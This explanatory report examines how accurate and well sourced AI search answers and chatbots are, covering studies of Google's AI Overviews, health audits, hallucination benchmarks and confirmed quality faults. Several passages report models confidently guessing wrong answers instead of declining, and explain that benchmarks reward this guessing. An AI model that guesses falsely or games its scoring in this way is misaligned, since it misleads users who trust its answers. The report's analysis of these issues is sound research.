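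Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection about unrepresentative questions is "somewhat valid." Few people ask Google when a Colombian municipality was founded, so the 9% error rate may not apply to ordinary searches. It cannot support the Times article's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Applying the rate to all of Google's five trillion searches a year gives about 51 million wrong answers an hour, but this assumes that every search brings up an overview. In the sample Xu and colleagues collected, 13.7% of searches did, which would reduce the estimate to about 7 million an hour even if the error rate were right.

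The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi, unlike NPR, did not test ordinary search results for comparison. The 9% error rate therefore does not show whether people would be better informed without the overviews.

The objection to AI graders matters more for support than for accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 only had to compare an overview with a known short answer to judge accuracy, but Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, had to check whether a passage backed up each sentence to judge support. Oumi's staff checked HallOumi++'s judgments by hand on 25 correct overviews and found only one kind of error, in about 3% of cases.

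An older, public version of the model did much worse in another test. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared it with human coders on 100 statements from overviews about health. The model agreed with the coders on 81 statements. Of the other 19, it rejected 16 that the coders considered supported, which was 24% of all the statements they accepted.

Such mistakes add up when one rejected claim makes the whole answer ungrounded. The overviews in Oumi's larger sample had about three claims each. If the grader wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, about 9% of fully supported three-claim answers will count as ungrounded. If it wrongly rejects 24%, more than half will. The 24% rate is probably too high for Oumi's test, because the newer model is probably better than the public one and medical statements may be harder to grade.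 But the share of answers Oumi calls ungrounded depends heavily on an error rate it estimated from 25 overviews.

### Support in trending searches

Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, avoided some of these problems by reading the full text of the cited pages. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they entered 55,393 queries from Google's lists of trending searches into its search engine. They collected 7,583 AI Overviews, which appeared for 65% of the queries worded as questions and for fewer than 10% of the others.

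A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then split the overviews into single facts and compared each one with all the pages that the overview cited. When two people regraded 100 of its verdicts, they agreed with 98. Of the 98,020 claims it checked, 11.0% were unsupported:

| Reason | Share of all claims |
|---|---|
| No cited page mentioned the claim | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicted it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagreed about it | 1.4% |

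Nearly two-thirds of the unsupported claims thus did not appear in the cited pages at all. One overview, for example, listed the ticketing site AXS as a seller of tickets for the Coachella music festival. The cited pages named the festival's own site and other sellers, but not AXS. A claim like this may well be true. Xu and colleagues checked only whether the overviews matched their sources, not whether the claims were true.

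The 11% is probably too high. The researchers could not read posts on Facebook, YouTube and other social media sites, which Google often cites. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Overviews about the weather also did badly, largely because Google takes current temperatures and forecasts from a live feed, and the researchers often saved the cited page hours or days later, when the numbers had changed. On the other hand, the splitting step missed about one fact in six, and nobody checked whether the sources supported those.

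The sample is also a poor match for Oumi's. Trending searches follow the news, and about half of those in the sample concerned sports. They include questions about who won an Oscar the night before, whereas SimpleQA's questions have had the same answers for years.

### Why 11% of claims can spoil more than half of answers

An unsupported rate of 11% sounds much better than Oumi's 56%, but the first is a share of claims and the second a share of answers. If an answer contains *n* claims and each is unsupported with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

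chance of at least one unsupported claim = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.11 and *n* = 7, the result is 56%. A tool can therefore have good sources for 89% of its claims and still give ungrounded answers more than half the time.

The overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had about 13 claims each. For that number, the formula gives a 78% chance of at least one unsupported claim, but only 58% of the overviews had one. The figure is lower because unsupported claims tend to occur together. While 42% of the overviews had none, more than half of the claims were unsupported in 205 of the 7,491 overviews that the researchers could check. This clustering is mostly good for readers, since it leaves more overviews with no unsupported claims than an even spread would.

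The two studies report similar results for answers but not for claims. In Oumi's larger sample, 33% of claims were unsupported, three times the 11% that Xu and colleagues found. Part of the gap probably comes from what each study counted as a claim. Oumi graded whole sentences, and a sentence can contain several facts. If each fact has an 11% chance of being unsupported, a sentence with three facts has a 30% chance of containing at least one unsupported fact, and a sentence with four has a 37% chance. The rest may come from Oumi's harder questions and its use of single passages instead of whole pages.

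### Questions about health

For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues asked Google 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025. They compared each AI Overview with the featured snippet, a passage that Google copies from one web page and highlights near the top of the results. Both appeared for 322 questions, and people graded every pair.

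The overview and the snippet were inconsistent in about a third of the pairs. They gave conflicting numbers in 19% of pairs and directly contradicted each other, such as "safe" against "unsafe," in only 2%. The other inconsistent pairs differed in other ways, such as how serious a risk was or whom the advice applied to. One of the conflicts was over how long baby acne lasts. The comparison does not show whether the overview or the snippet was wrong, so a third is not the error rate of the overviews.

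Hu and colleagues rated 97% of the overviews as highly relevant to the question, but only 11% advised the reader to consult a health professional. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need that advice. A question about when babies start to smile may not need it. They also found 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden. About 16% of these had little to do with the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, so Google was already hiding some of its worst answers.

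In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues tested overviews using 3,611 questions and doctors' grading criteria from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, for instance, the overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited included that advice.

The public HallOumi model found support for 47% of the statements it could check. Because it was stricter than the human coders, the researchers corrected the figure with a formula from medical screening:

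corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here, sensitivity is the share of supported statements that the model accepts (76.1%), and specificity is the share of unsupported statements that it rejects (90.9%). The result is 57%, but both rates come from only 100 statements, so the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 69%. Another fifth of the overviews' content was factual statements with no citation.

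Even the corrected figure is far below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found for trending searches, but Agnoli and colleagues used a test that was stricter in one way. They accepted only the pages cited for the statement itself, so a statement failed if its evidence was on a page that the overview cited elsewhere.

| | SimpleQA questions | Trending searches | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
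| Unit that graders checked | Sentence | Single fact | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Evidence they accepted | Linked passages | All cited pages | Pages cited for that paragraph or bullet point |
| Share supported | 67% | 89% | 57% |

With so many differences, the lower September figure does not show that support got worse during 2026. The health questions were also long, with a median of 31 words, and support was somewhat weaker for questions that needed more medical detail.

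For 2,065 of the overviews, the doctors' criteria named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of those overviews made at least one such claim. That is about 13% of all the overviews in the study, although the others may contain errors that the doctors did not anticipate. The overviews did much better on emergencies, advising people to seek care with appropriate urgency in 95% of 413 cases. Most of the points they lost were for leaving things out, partly because they are short and the doctors wrote the criteria for longer chatbot replies. Another language model, GPT-4.1, applied the criteria, and in an earlier check it had agreed with doctors about as closely as doctors agreed with one another.

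An overview's accuracy had almost no correlation with how well its sources supported it. Overviews without citations scored 40% on accuracy and completeness, compared with 39% for those with citations. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write mostly from what it learned in training, or may find its sources after writing the answer. Either would help explain how accuracy could rise in Oumi's test while support fell. The online pages may also be outdated or contradict medical consensus, in which case an overview that followed them faithfully would lose points.

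### The 60% figure from 2025

A test that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran in early 2025 produced a much worse result than any of these. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported that eight AI search tools together answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly. The test did not ask the tools about facts in the ordinary sense, so this figure is not a general error rate for AI search.

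The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, for 1,600 queries in all. They asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They counted a reply as partly incorrect if it named the right publisher but gave the wrong link. Some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, so declining to answer was sometimes the right response. The task was still reasonable, because an ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article among the first three results.

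Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 replies, 154 cited links that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free ones but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined less often. The researchers ran each query once and warned against extending the results to all models or news organizations.

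Newer tests measure different tasks, so they cannot show how much the tools have improved at tracing quotations to their sources. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, for example, tested whether models could answer questions about BBC stories. It also found that models that cited sources more often were not reliably more accurate. GPT-5 cited sources in 98% of its replies and Gemini 3 Pro in only 85%, but Gemini was more accurate. The test covered only six models, though, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship between citation rate and accuracy.

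In a Canadian study closer to the Tow Center's subject, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) asked AI models about 140 news articles with web search switched on. Of the replies, 52% linked to a Canadian news outlet, but only 28% named one in the text. A reader who did not look at the links would usually not have learned which newsroom had reported the story.

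## Do newer language models make up more than older ones?

Some new models have made up more than the ones they replaced, but the best models of late 2026 give far fewer false answers from memory than those of 2025. On one set of hard questions, the top-scoring model now gives false answers to about 12%, compared with 39% and 49% for two leading models in November 2025. The belief that hallucination gets worse as models advance comes mainly from two earlier results, both from tests where the models apparently couldn't search the web.

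### Where the claim comes from

In September 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* in *Nature*. They tested models from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the openly available BLOOM) on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reworking information. None of the models could look anything up. The researchers graded each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant, meaning it did not really answer the question.

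In the *Nature* study, larger models and models trained further to follow instructions gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and often gave a plausible wrong answer instead. Several of these models gave a wrong answer, rather than avoiding the question, on more than 60% of the questions they did not get right. The researchers found no level of difficulty at which the models stopped making mistakes. NewsGuard's audits later found a similar fall in refusals on news hoaxes. But the newest model in the *Nature* study was GPT-4, from 2023, so the study cannot show what happened afterwards.

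The other result came from OpenAI (2025), which released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the system card, a safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI reported the models' scores on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly known facts about people. The hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. The table also includes scores on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts that Oumi later used on AI Overviews. The rows for unanswered questions and error rates can be calculated from the other rows if OpenAI's percentages are shares of all questions.

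| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA: no answer | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| PersonQA: error rate among those answered | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| SimpleQA: right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| SimpleQA: no answer | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| SimpleQA: error rate among those answered | 48% | 51% | 80% |

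OpenAI did not state whether the models could search the web during these tests, but they almost certainly could not, because a model that could look up the SimpleQA answers would be very unlikely to get only 20% right.

Out of every 100 questions about people, o3 answered 92 and o1 only 63. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions that o1 answered, then 12 of its 29 extra answers were right and 17 were wrong. The hallucination rate could therefore have doubled entirely because o3 guessed at questions that o1 declined. OpenAI similarly observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones, but said it needed more research to understand the cause. With a right answer again counted as a gain of 1 and a false one as a loss of *c*, o3 beats o1 on PersonQA only if *c* is below about 0.7.

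The 48% for o4-mini is weaker evidence about newer models, because comparing o4-mini with o1 mixes the effect of size with the effect of age. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because it is a small model, and small models store less knowledge about the world.

Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI did not seem to have published further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the rise from 16% to 33% was interesting enough for dozens of headlines. On SimpleQA, which anyone can inspect, the share of wrong answers rose much less, from 44% to 51%.

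### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The paper explains such errors in two steps, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training text. Spelling follows patterns a model can learn, but a person's birthday can't be inferred from their name. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate at the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. So a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will produce false ones.

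They also estimate how many errors to expect on facts without a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after this stage. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others the text leaves out. If nearly every birthday appeared many times, the text would probably leave out few.

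The proof applies to models whose probabilities match how often they are right, and this first stage tends to produce such models. It does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover, reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate.

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know," so a guess never lowers the score, and one with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 points on average. A developer who chooses between two versions of a model by their test scores will prefer the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading.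 The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit for "I don't know," but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. For a model with probability *p* of being right,

expected score from answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when *p*, the model's confidence in its answer, is greater than the threshold *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. If it is 60% sure, it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should say it does not know.

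The deduction plays the same role as the loss *c*, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of *c*/(1 + *c*). Someone who thinks a false answer does 12 times as much harm as a right answer does good should want a tool to answer only when it is at least 92% sure.

Deducting points for wrong answers is an old idea, once used by the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because the right level of caution depends on the penalty, so no single model would be best for every hidden penalty. They also want to change how the main benchmarks are graded, because adding more hallucination tests would still leave developers who compete on the main ones with a reason to reward guessing.

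One weakness of the argument is that Kalai and colleagues relied on proofs and a survey of benchmarks, and did not retrain a model under the new scoring to see how much less it would hallucinate. A company can also penalize false answers in its own training regardless of what public benchmarks reward, so the benchmarks may matter less than the paper suggests.

The scoring also works only if a model can judge its own confidence. A chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint from OpenAI shows that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but less closely afterward. The training that makes a model more useful in conversation may therefore make it worse at judging its own confidence. A company might also worry that customers would leave a chatbot that often said "I don't know" for one that always answered.

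No major lab appears to have announced that it now grades its main benchmarks with stated thresholds. That includes OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked. But Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm, does deduct points for wrong answers.

### Scores on a test that penalizes guessing

The firm introduced its test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The questions cover business, the humanities and social sciences, science and mathematics, health, law and software engineering, and models answer them from memory. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and refusals count as zero. A model therefore gains by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

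When the test launched in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero. On an Artificial Analysis ranking from the period of GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 33. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 raised the best score to 43 on a later ranking, and GPT-6 Astra reached 44 on the one that followed its launch in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test. The change of version does not explain the jump, because v1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

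The firm also reports a "hallucination rate," which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This rate leaves out right answers, so it differs from both the false-answer rate and the error rate among answered questions. The table shows all three. Figures that Artificial Analysis does not give are calculated from the others, and the error rates leave out partly right answers.

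| Model | Right | Wrong (false-answer rate) | Error rate among those answered | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 65% | 22% | 25% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67% | 24% | 26% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026, v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% |

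Claude Fable 5.1 has a higher "hallucination rate" than Grok 4, although it gives far fewer false answers. It answers so many more questions correctly that few remain, and it guesses at most of those. GPT-5.5 has the highest rate in the table but gives fewer false answers than GPT-5. Someone who compared only the last column could conclude that models got worse between 2025 and mid-2026, even though both of the other error measures improved.

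New releases sometimes do make more errors. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on September 1 that Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than Fable 5. Its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Calculated from these figures, right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score did not change. On this test, Fable 5 is therefore better for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

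Artificial Analysis (2026) found on September 9 that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. Because Astra also got more questions right, its false-answer rate must have fallen by at least 44%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon now have the lowest hallucination rates on the test, at 4%. Each therefore gives a false answer to at most about 4% of all the questions, a third as many as Fable 5.2. But their net scores are no higher than 64, so they get at most about two-thirds of the questions right, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. A person who can easily look up whatever a model declines to answer may be better off with one of the Gemini models.

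A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In the rankings before v1.1, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. It is a very small model that can hardly have known many of the answers, so it must have declined most of the questions. Whether small models hallucinate more, as OpenAI claimed about o4-mini, therefore depends on whether they guess rather than decline.

Models could also do well on such a test by memorizing the published questions and answers. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the average net score differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

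### OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT conversations

Short questions with one answer are a small part of what people ask chatbots. OpenAI also grades whole replies to prompts based on ChatGPT conversations, using a language model with web access to look for factual errors. The results therefore include factual errors that aren't hallucinations in the strict sense.

The share of replies with major errors has fallen since GPT-5, but not with every release. According to OpenAI figures reported by Aigazine, an AI news site, 7.3% of replies from GPT-5 Thinking contained at least one major error. The share rose to 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. That is about a third lower than for GPT-5.1, but only about a fifth lower than for GPT-5.

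Later announcements gave relative improvements. According to The Verge (2026), OpenAI said in May that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. On August 6, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an update meant to make ChatGPT "more reliable with facts." On the same three subjects, replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, for paying users, were 68% less likely than those from GPT-5.5 Instant to contain at least one factual error. Replies from GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users, were 62% less likely to contain one. OpenAI attributed the improvement to better use of the sources ChatGPT finds, so the improvement applies to answers based on web search as well as memory.

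The system card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives a less favorable picture of the free model, Luna. OpenAI used three sets of prompts: high-stakes questions, ordinary conversations that depend heavily on facts, and conversations in which users had flagged an error. GPT-5.6 Sol cut error rates by roughly 60% on all three. Luna achieved that reduction only on the high-stakes prompts, the set that OpenAI used in its announcement. On the other two, it cut error rates by roughly 30%.

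Shorter replies contain fewer claims that might be wrong, but this could explain only part of the improvement. On HealthBench, the set of health conversations, Sol's replies averaged 1,514 characters, about a fifth fewer than the 1,922 of GPT-5.5 Instant. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, cutting a reply from ten claims to eight lowers the chance that it contains an error from 26% to 22%. That is a reduction of about a sixth, far less than 68%.

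OpenAI chose the prompts with flagged errors because earlier models had failed on them, so a new model would probably do better on them even if it made just as many mistakes elsewhere. The ordinary fact-heavy conversations are therefore better evidence, and Sol's improvement on them was about as large. OpenAI warns that all three sets are deliberately difficult and do not show how often ChatGPT makes errors in normal use.

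For its next model, OpenAI reported results only for the flagged conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when the model spends little time reasoning. Choosing past failures biases this comparison less if most of the flagged replies came from models older than Sol, because neither Astra nor Sol would have produced those replies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* later claimed better factuality for two cheaper models trained with similar methods.

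We can't multiply these percentages to get one long-run improvement, because some are based on claims and others on replies, and OpenAI changes its prompts and graders over time. OpenAI also chooses which comparisons to publish. The gains on AA-Omniscience, which an outside firm runs, make the overall trend of improvement more credible.

### Errors that build up in long replies

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) gives a different reason to think that bigger models are less reliable. It compared models of different sizes from three families, partly on real chat logs, using a stronger model (the "oracle") as a stand-in for the truth. At the start of a reply, bigger models were closer to the oracle than smaller ones, with a gap up to seven times smaller. But as the reply went on, the bigger models deteriorated up to 39 times as fast.

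At each point in the text, Chakrabarti measures the disagreement between the model and the oracle as

δ = log *p*<sub>M</sub> − log *p*<sub>O</sub>

where *p*<sub>M</sub> and *p*<sub>O</sub> are the probabilities that the model and the oracle give to the next piece of text. The average of δ² then splits into two parts, the square of the average disagreement and its variance. The model's own uncertainty is related only to the first part. The variance depends on which piece of text the model happens to pick, and nothing in its uncertainty warns of it. Between models with 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), the variance grew from 31% to 49% of the total.

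If this holds for larger models, telling a model to answer only when it is confident will leave many errors in long replies. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA would miss these errors too, because their answers are too short for mistakes to build up.

However, Chakrabarti compares bigger models with smaller ones, not newer with older. The 14-billion-parameter model is also small by current standards, and a 39-fold increase may start from a very low level. OpenAI grades whole replies in its tests, so accumulated errors would count, and the results still show improvement. If mistakes build up faster in its newer models, other gains have so far outweighed the effect.

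### Knowing when to search

For an AI answer tool, a model's ability to recognize gaps in its knowledge may matter more than how much it knows. *AA-Omniscience* suggests that models with modest knowledge but low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may work well with search because they can avoid guessing when they lack an answer. A model that guesses confidently is more likely to answer without searching.

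The same ability helps when a search fails. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally require a web search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final reply omitted this fact. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

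## What can make a tool's answers worse after it is released?

An AI answer tool can get worse even if its language model stays the same, because the company can change how it runs the model and other people can change the web pages that the tool retrieves. Users usually don't see either change. Companies have confirmed several faults that made answers worse for hours or weeks, but it is hard to tell whether a single bad answer comes from a fault or from ordinary variation between replies. False and self-promoting web pages have also led to false answers, although the known cases don't show what share of all errors such pages cause.

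### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the spring of 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and a paper that July seemed to confirm it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the model. In one test, which asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

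All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added a test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always called these prime too, while the June version almost always called them composite. On this evidence, both versions were guessing, and only the answer they usually guessed had changed.

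Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's score still fell, from 84% to 51%, which suggests that the March version was doing more than guessing. But it may have been using only a simple shortcut. About two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range they used, end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on a test that is half primes. The reply's composite numbers had no factors below 30, so this shortcut would have wrongly labeled all of them prime.

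The transcripts fit this explanation. In March, GPT-4 correctly rejected 16450 because it is even and 9175 because it is divisible by 5, but it wrongly wrote that 4323 is not divisible by 3. The March version wrote out its steps as instructed, while the June version usually replied with a single word, so the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, even the March version scored only 60%.

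The reply distinguishes what a model can do from what it does when someone asks. A model gains its abilities in the long first stage of training, which companies do not repeat for an existing model, but they often adjust its behavior afterward. An adjustment can hide an ability without removing it. That is a good reason not to conclude that GPT-4 had become less capable, but a person who used the same prompt in March and June still got worse answers. GPT-3.5, however, improved from 50% to 76% on the prime-number test, and GPT-4 got better at questions that require several facts.

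### Faults that companies have confirmed

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began using a router, a program that chooses which version of the model answers each prompt. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* lists four versions, from "nano" to "pro," and an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks. The router broke down for part of launch day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. In a post that Willison reproduced, Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Until then, someone who got a poor answer could not easily tell whether GPT-5 had failed or a smaller version had replied.

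Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate bugs that made some of Claude's replies worse in August and early September 2025.

The first bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. Starting August 5, it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic among servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of them. Once a message went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too. Some people therefore had a run of bad replies while others noticed nothing, so people could disagree about Claude even if they all described their experience accurately.

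The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third was harder to see. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks at random among the likely ones, but a shortcut for finding those words sometimes dropped the most probable one. If that word was the right name or year, Claude could make a factual error it would otherwise have avoided.

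An outside audit could easily have missed the first bug. If an audit had put 500 questions to Sonnet 4 in mid-August, about four would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all four answers had been wrong as a result, accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point, which is within the margin of error of about 3 points for a score of 85% on 500 questions. In the worst hour, 80 of the 500 would have gone to the wrong servers. An audit in that hour might have found a steep decline, but one two weeks later might have found none.

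Anthropic's own tests missed the problem too, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company noticed more complaints online but did not at first connect them with its changes. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or the time of day. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, but its admission that its tests missed the problem is more credible because it is embarrassing. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison writes that complaints of decline often turn out to be unfounded, which makes this confirmed case notable.

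Anthropic investigated another wave of complaints in the spring of 2026, this time about its programming tool, Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program look frozen. In its tests, this had made results slightly worse and replies much faster. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. On April 16, it instructed Claude to keep most final replies to 100 words or fewer. Weeks of testing had found no harm from this, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure.

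Anthropic had reversed all three changes by April 20. They affected programming rather than search, but chatbots with web search have similar settings. In August 2026, for example, ChatGPT gained a slider that lets paying users choose how much thought goes into each reply. In the first of its changes, Anthropic chose speed over quality and told users so in the program. Most kept the new default, so many people may have had worse results from a setting they could have changed.

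### How ChatGPT's searches changed in August 2026

Companies can also change how a tool searches without describing the change. Adding "site:" and a web address to a query limits the search to one website. Willison reports that Promptwatch, a company that tracks how brands appear in chatbots' answers, had for weeks found this instruction in 0.3% to 0.5% of ChatGPT's searches, then found it in 16% to 17% on August 8, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced its GPT-5.6 update without mentioning searches limited to particular sites.

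A second tracking company, Searchable, found almost the same jump. In its *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* (2026), the share of such searches rose from 0.2% to 18%, and the number of pages ChatGPT lists as consulted rose from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer. Both companies read the lists that ChatGPT shows its users, so OpenAI may just have started to show more of what it was already doing. That can't explain everything, because links in the answers themselves also rose, from 0.49 to 0.82 per answer.

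The search-marketing company Dejan (2026) found no jump in its own records, where none of the 371 searches captured on August 8 used the instruction. But Dejan was using GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's programming interface, while the ChatGPT app was moving to GPT-5.6, so the two findings are compatible. In Dejan's records from earlier in the year, searches with the instruction made up 5% to 6% of those by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then almost disappeared with GPT-5.5. A new model can therefore search differently even when the user types the same question.

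It is unclear whether the August change made answers better or worse, because the trackers measured sources, not accuracy. Government sites gained a larger share of the pages that ChatGPT read, with the US Food and Drug Administration's share growing more than fivefold, while the shares of review sites and news media fell. Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* suggests that the aim was to reduce spam, which is plausible but a guess. The share of links in answers that led to companies' own websites also rose, by 80%. That probably helps people find a product's dimensions, but not judge its quality.

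Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from an average of 3.83% to 0.52%, according to Promptwatch figures in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Promptwatch thinks the obvious explanation is a change in how ChatGPT selects sources, but it does not rule out a fault in its own data. Searchable found that ChatGPT's searches mentioning Reddit fell by only 25%, while the number of Reddit pages it read fell by 87%. If ChatGPT had stopped favoring Reddit, the searches should have fallen by about as much as the pages. Searchable therefore concludes that ChatGPT lost access to the site, although Searchable's two data suppliers disagreed about the size of the drop.

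How often ChatGPT searches the web has also varied. MediaPost's *Search fills the gaps for AI chat* (2026) reports that the share of sessions with search switched on ranged from 15% to 66.3% over the period studied by Semrush, a marketing-software company. If two audits let ChatGPT decide whether to search, one may mostly test what it learned in training and the other mostly how it uses web pages.

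### Telling a decline from ordinary variation

Suppose a tool answers a certain question correctly nine times out of ten and never changes. If 1,000 people each ask it once in spring and once in autumn, about 90 will get a right answer followed by a wrong one, which looks like a decline. About 90 others will get a wrong answer followed by a right one, but they have less reason to complain online. Someone would have to ask the question about 200 times before a change and 200 times after it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 80%.

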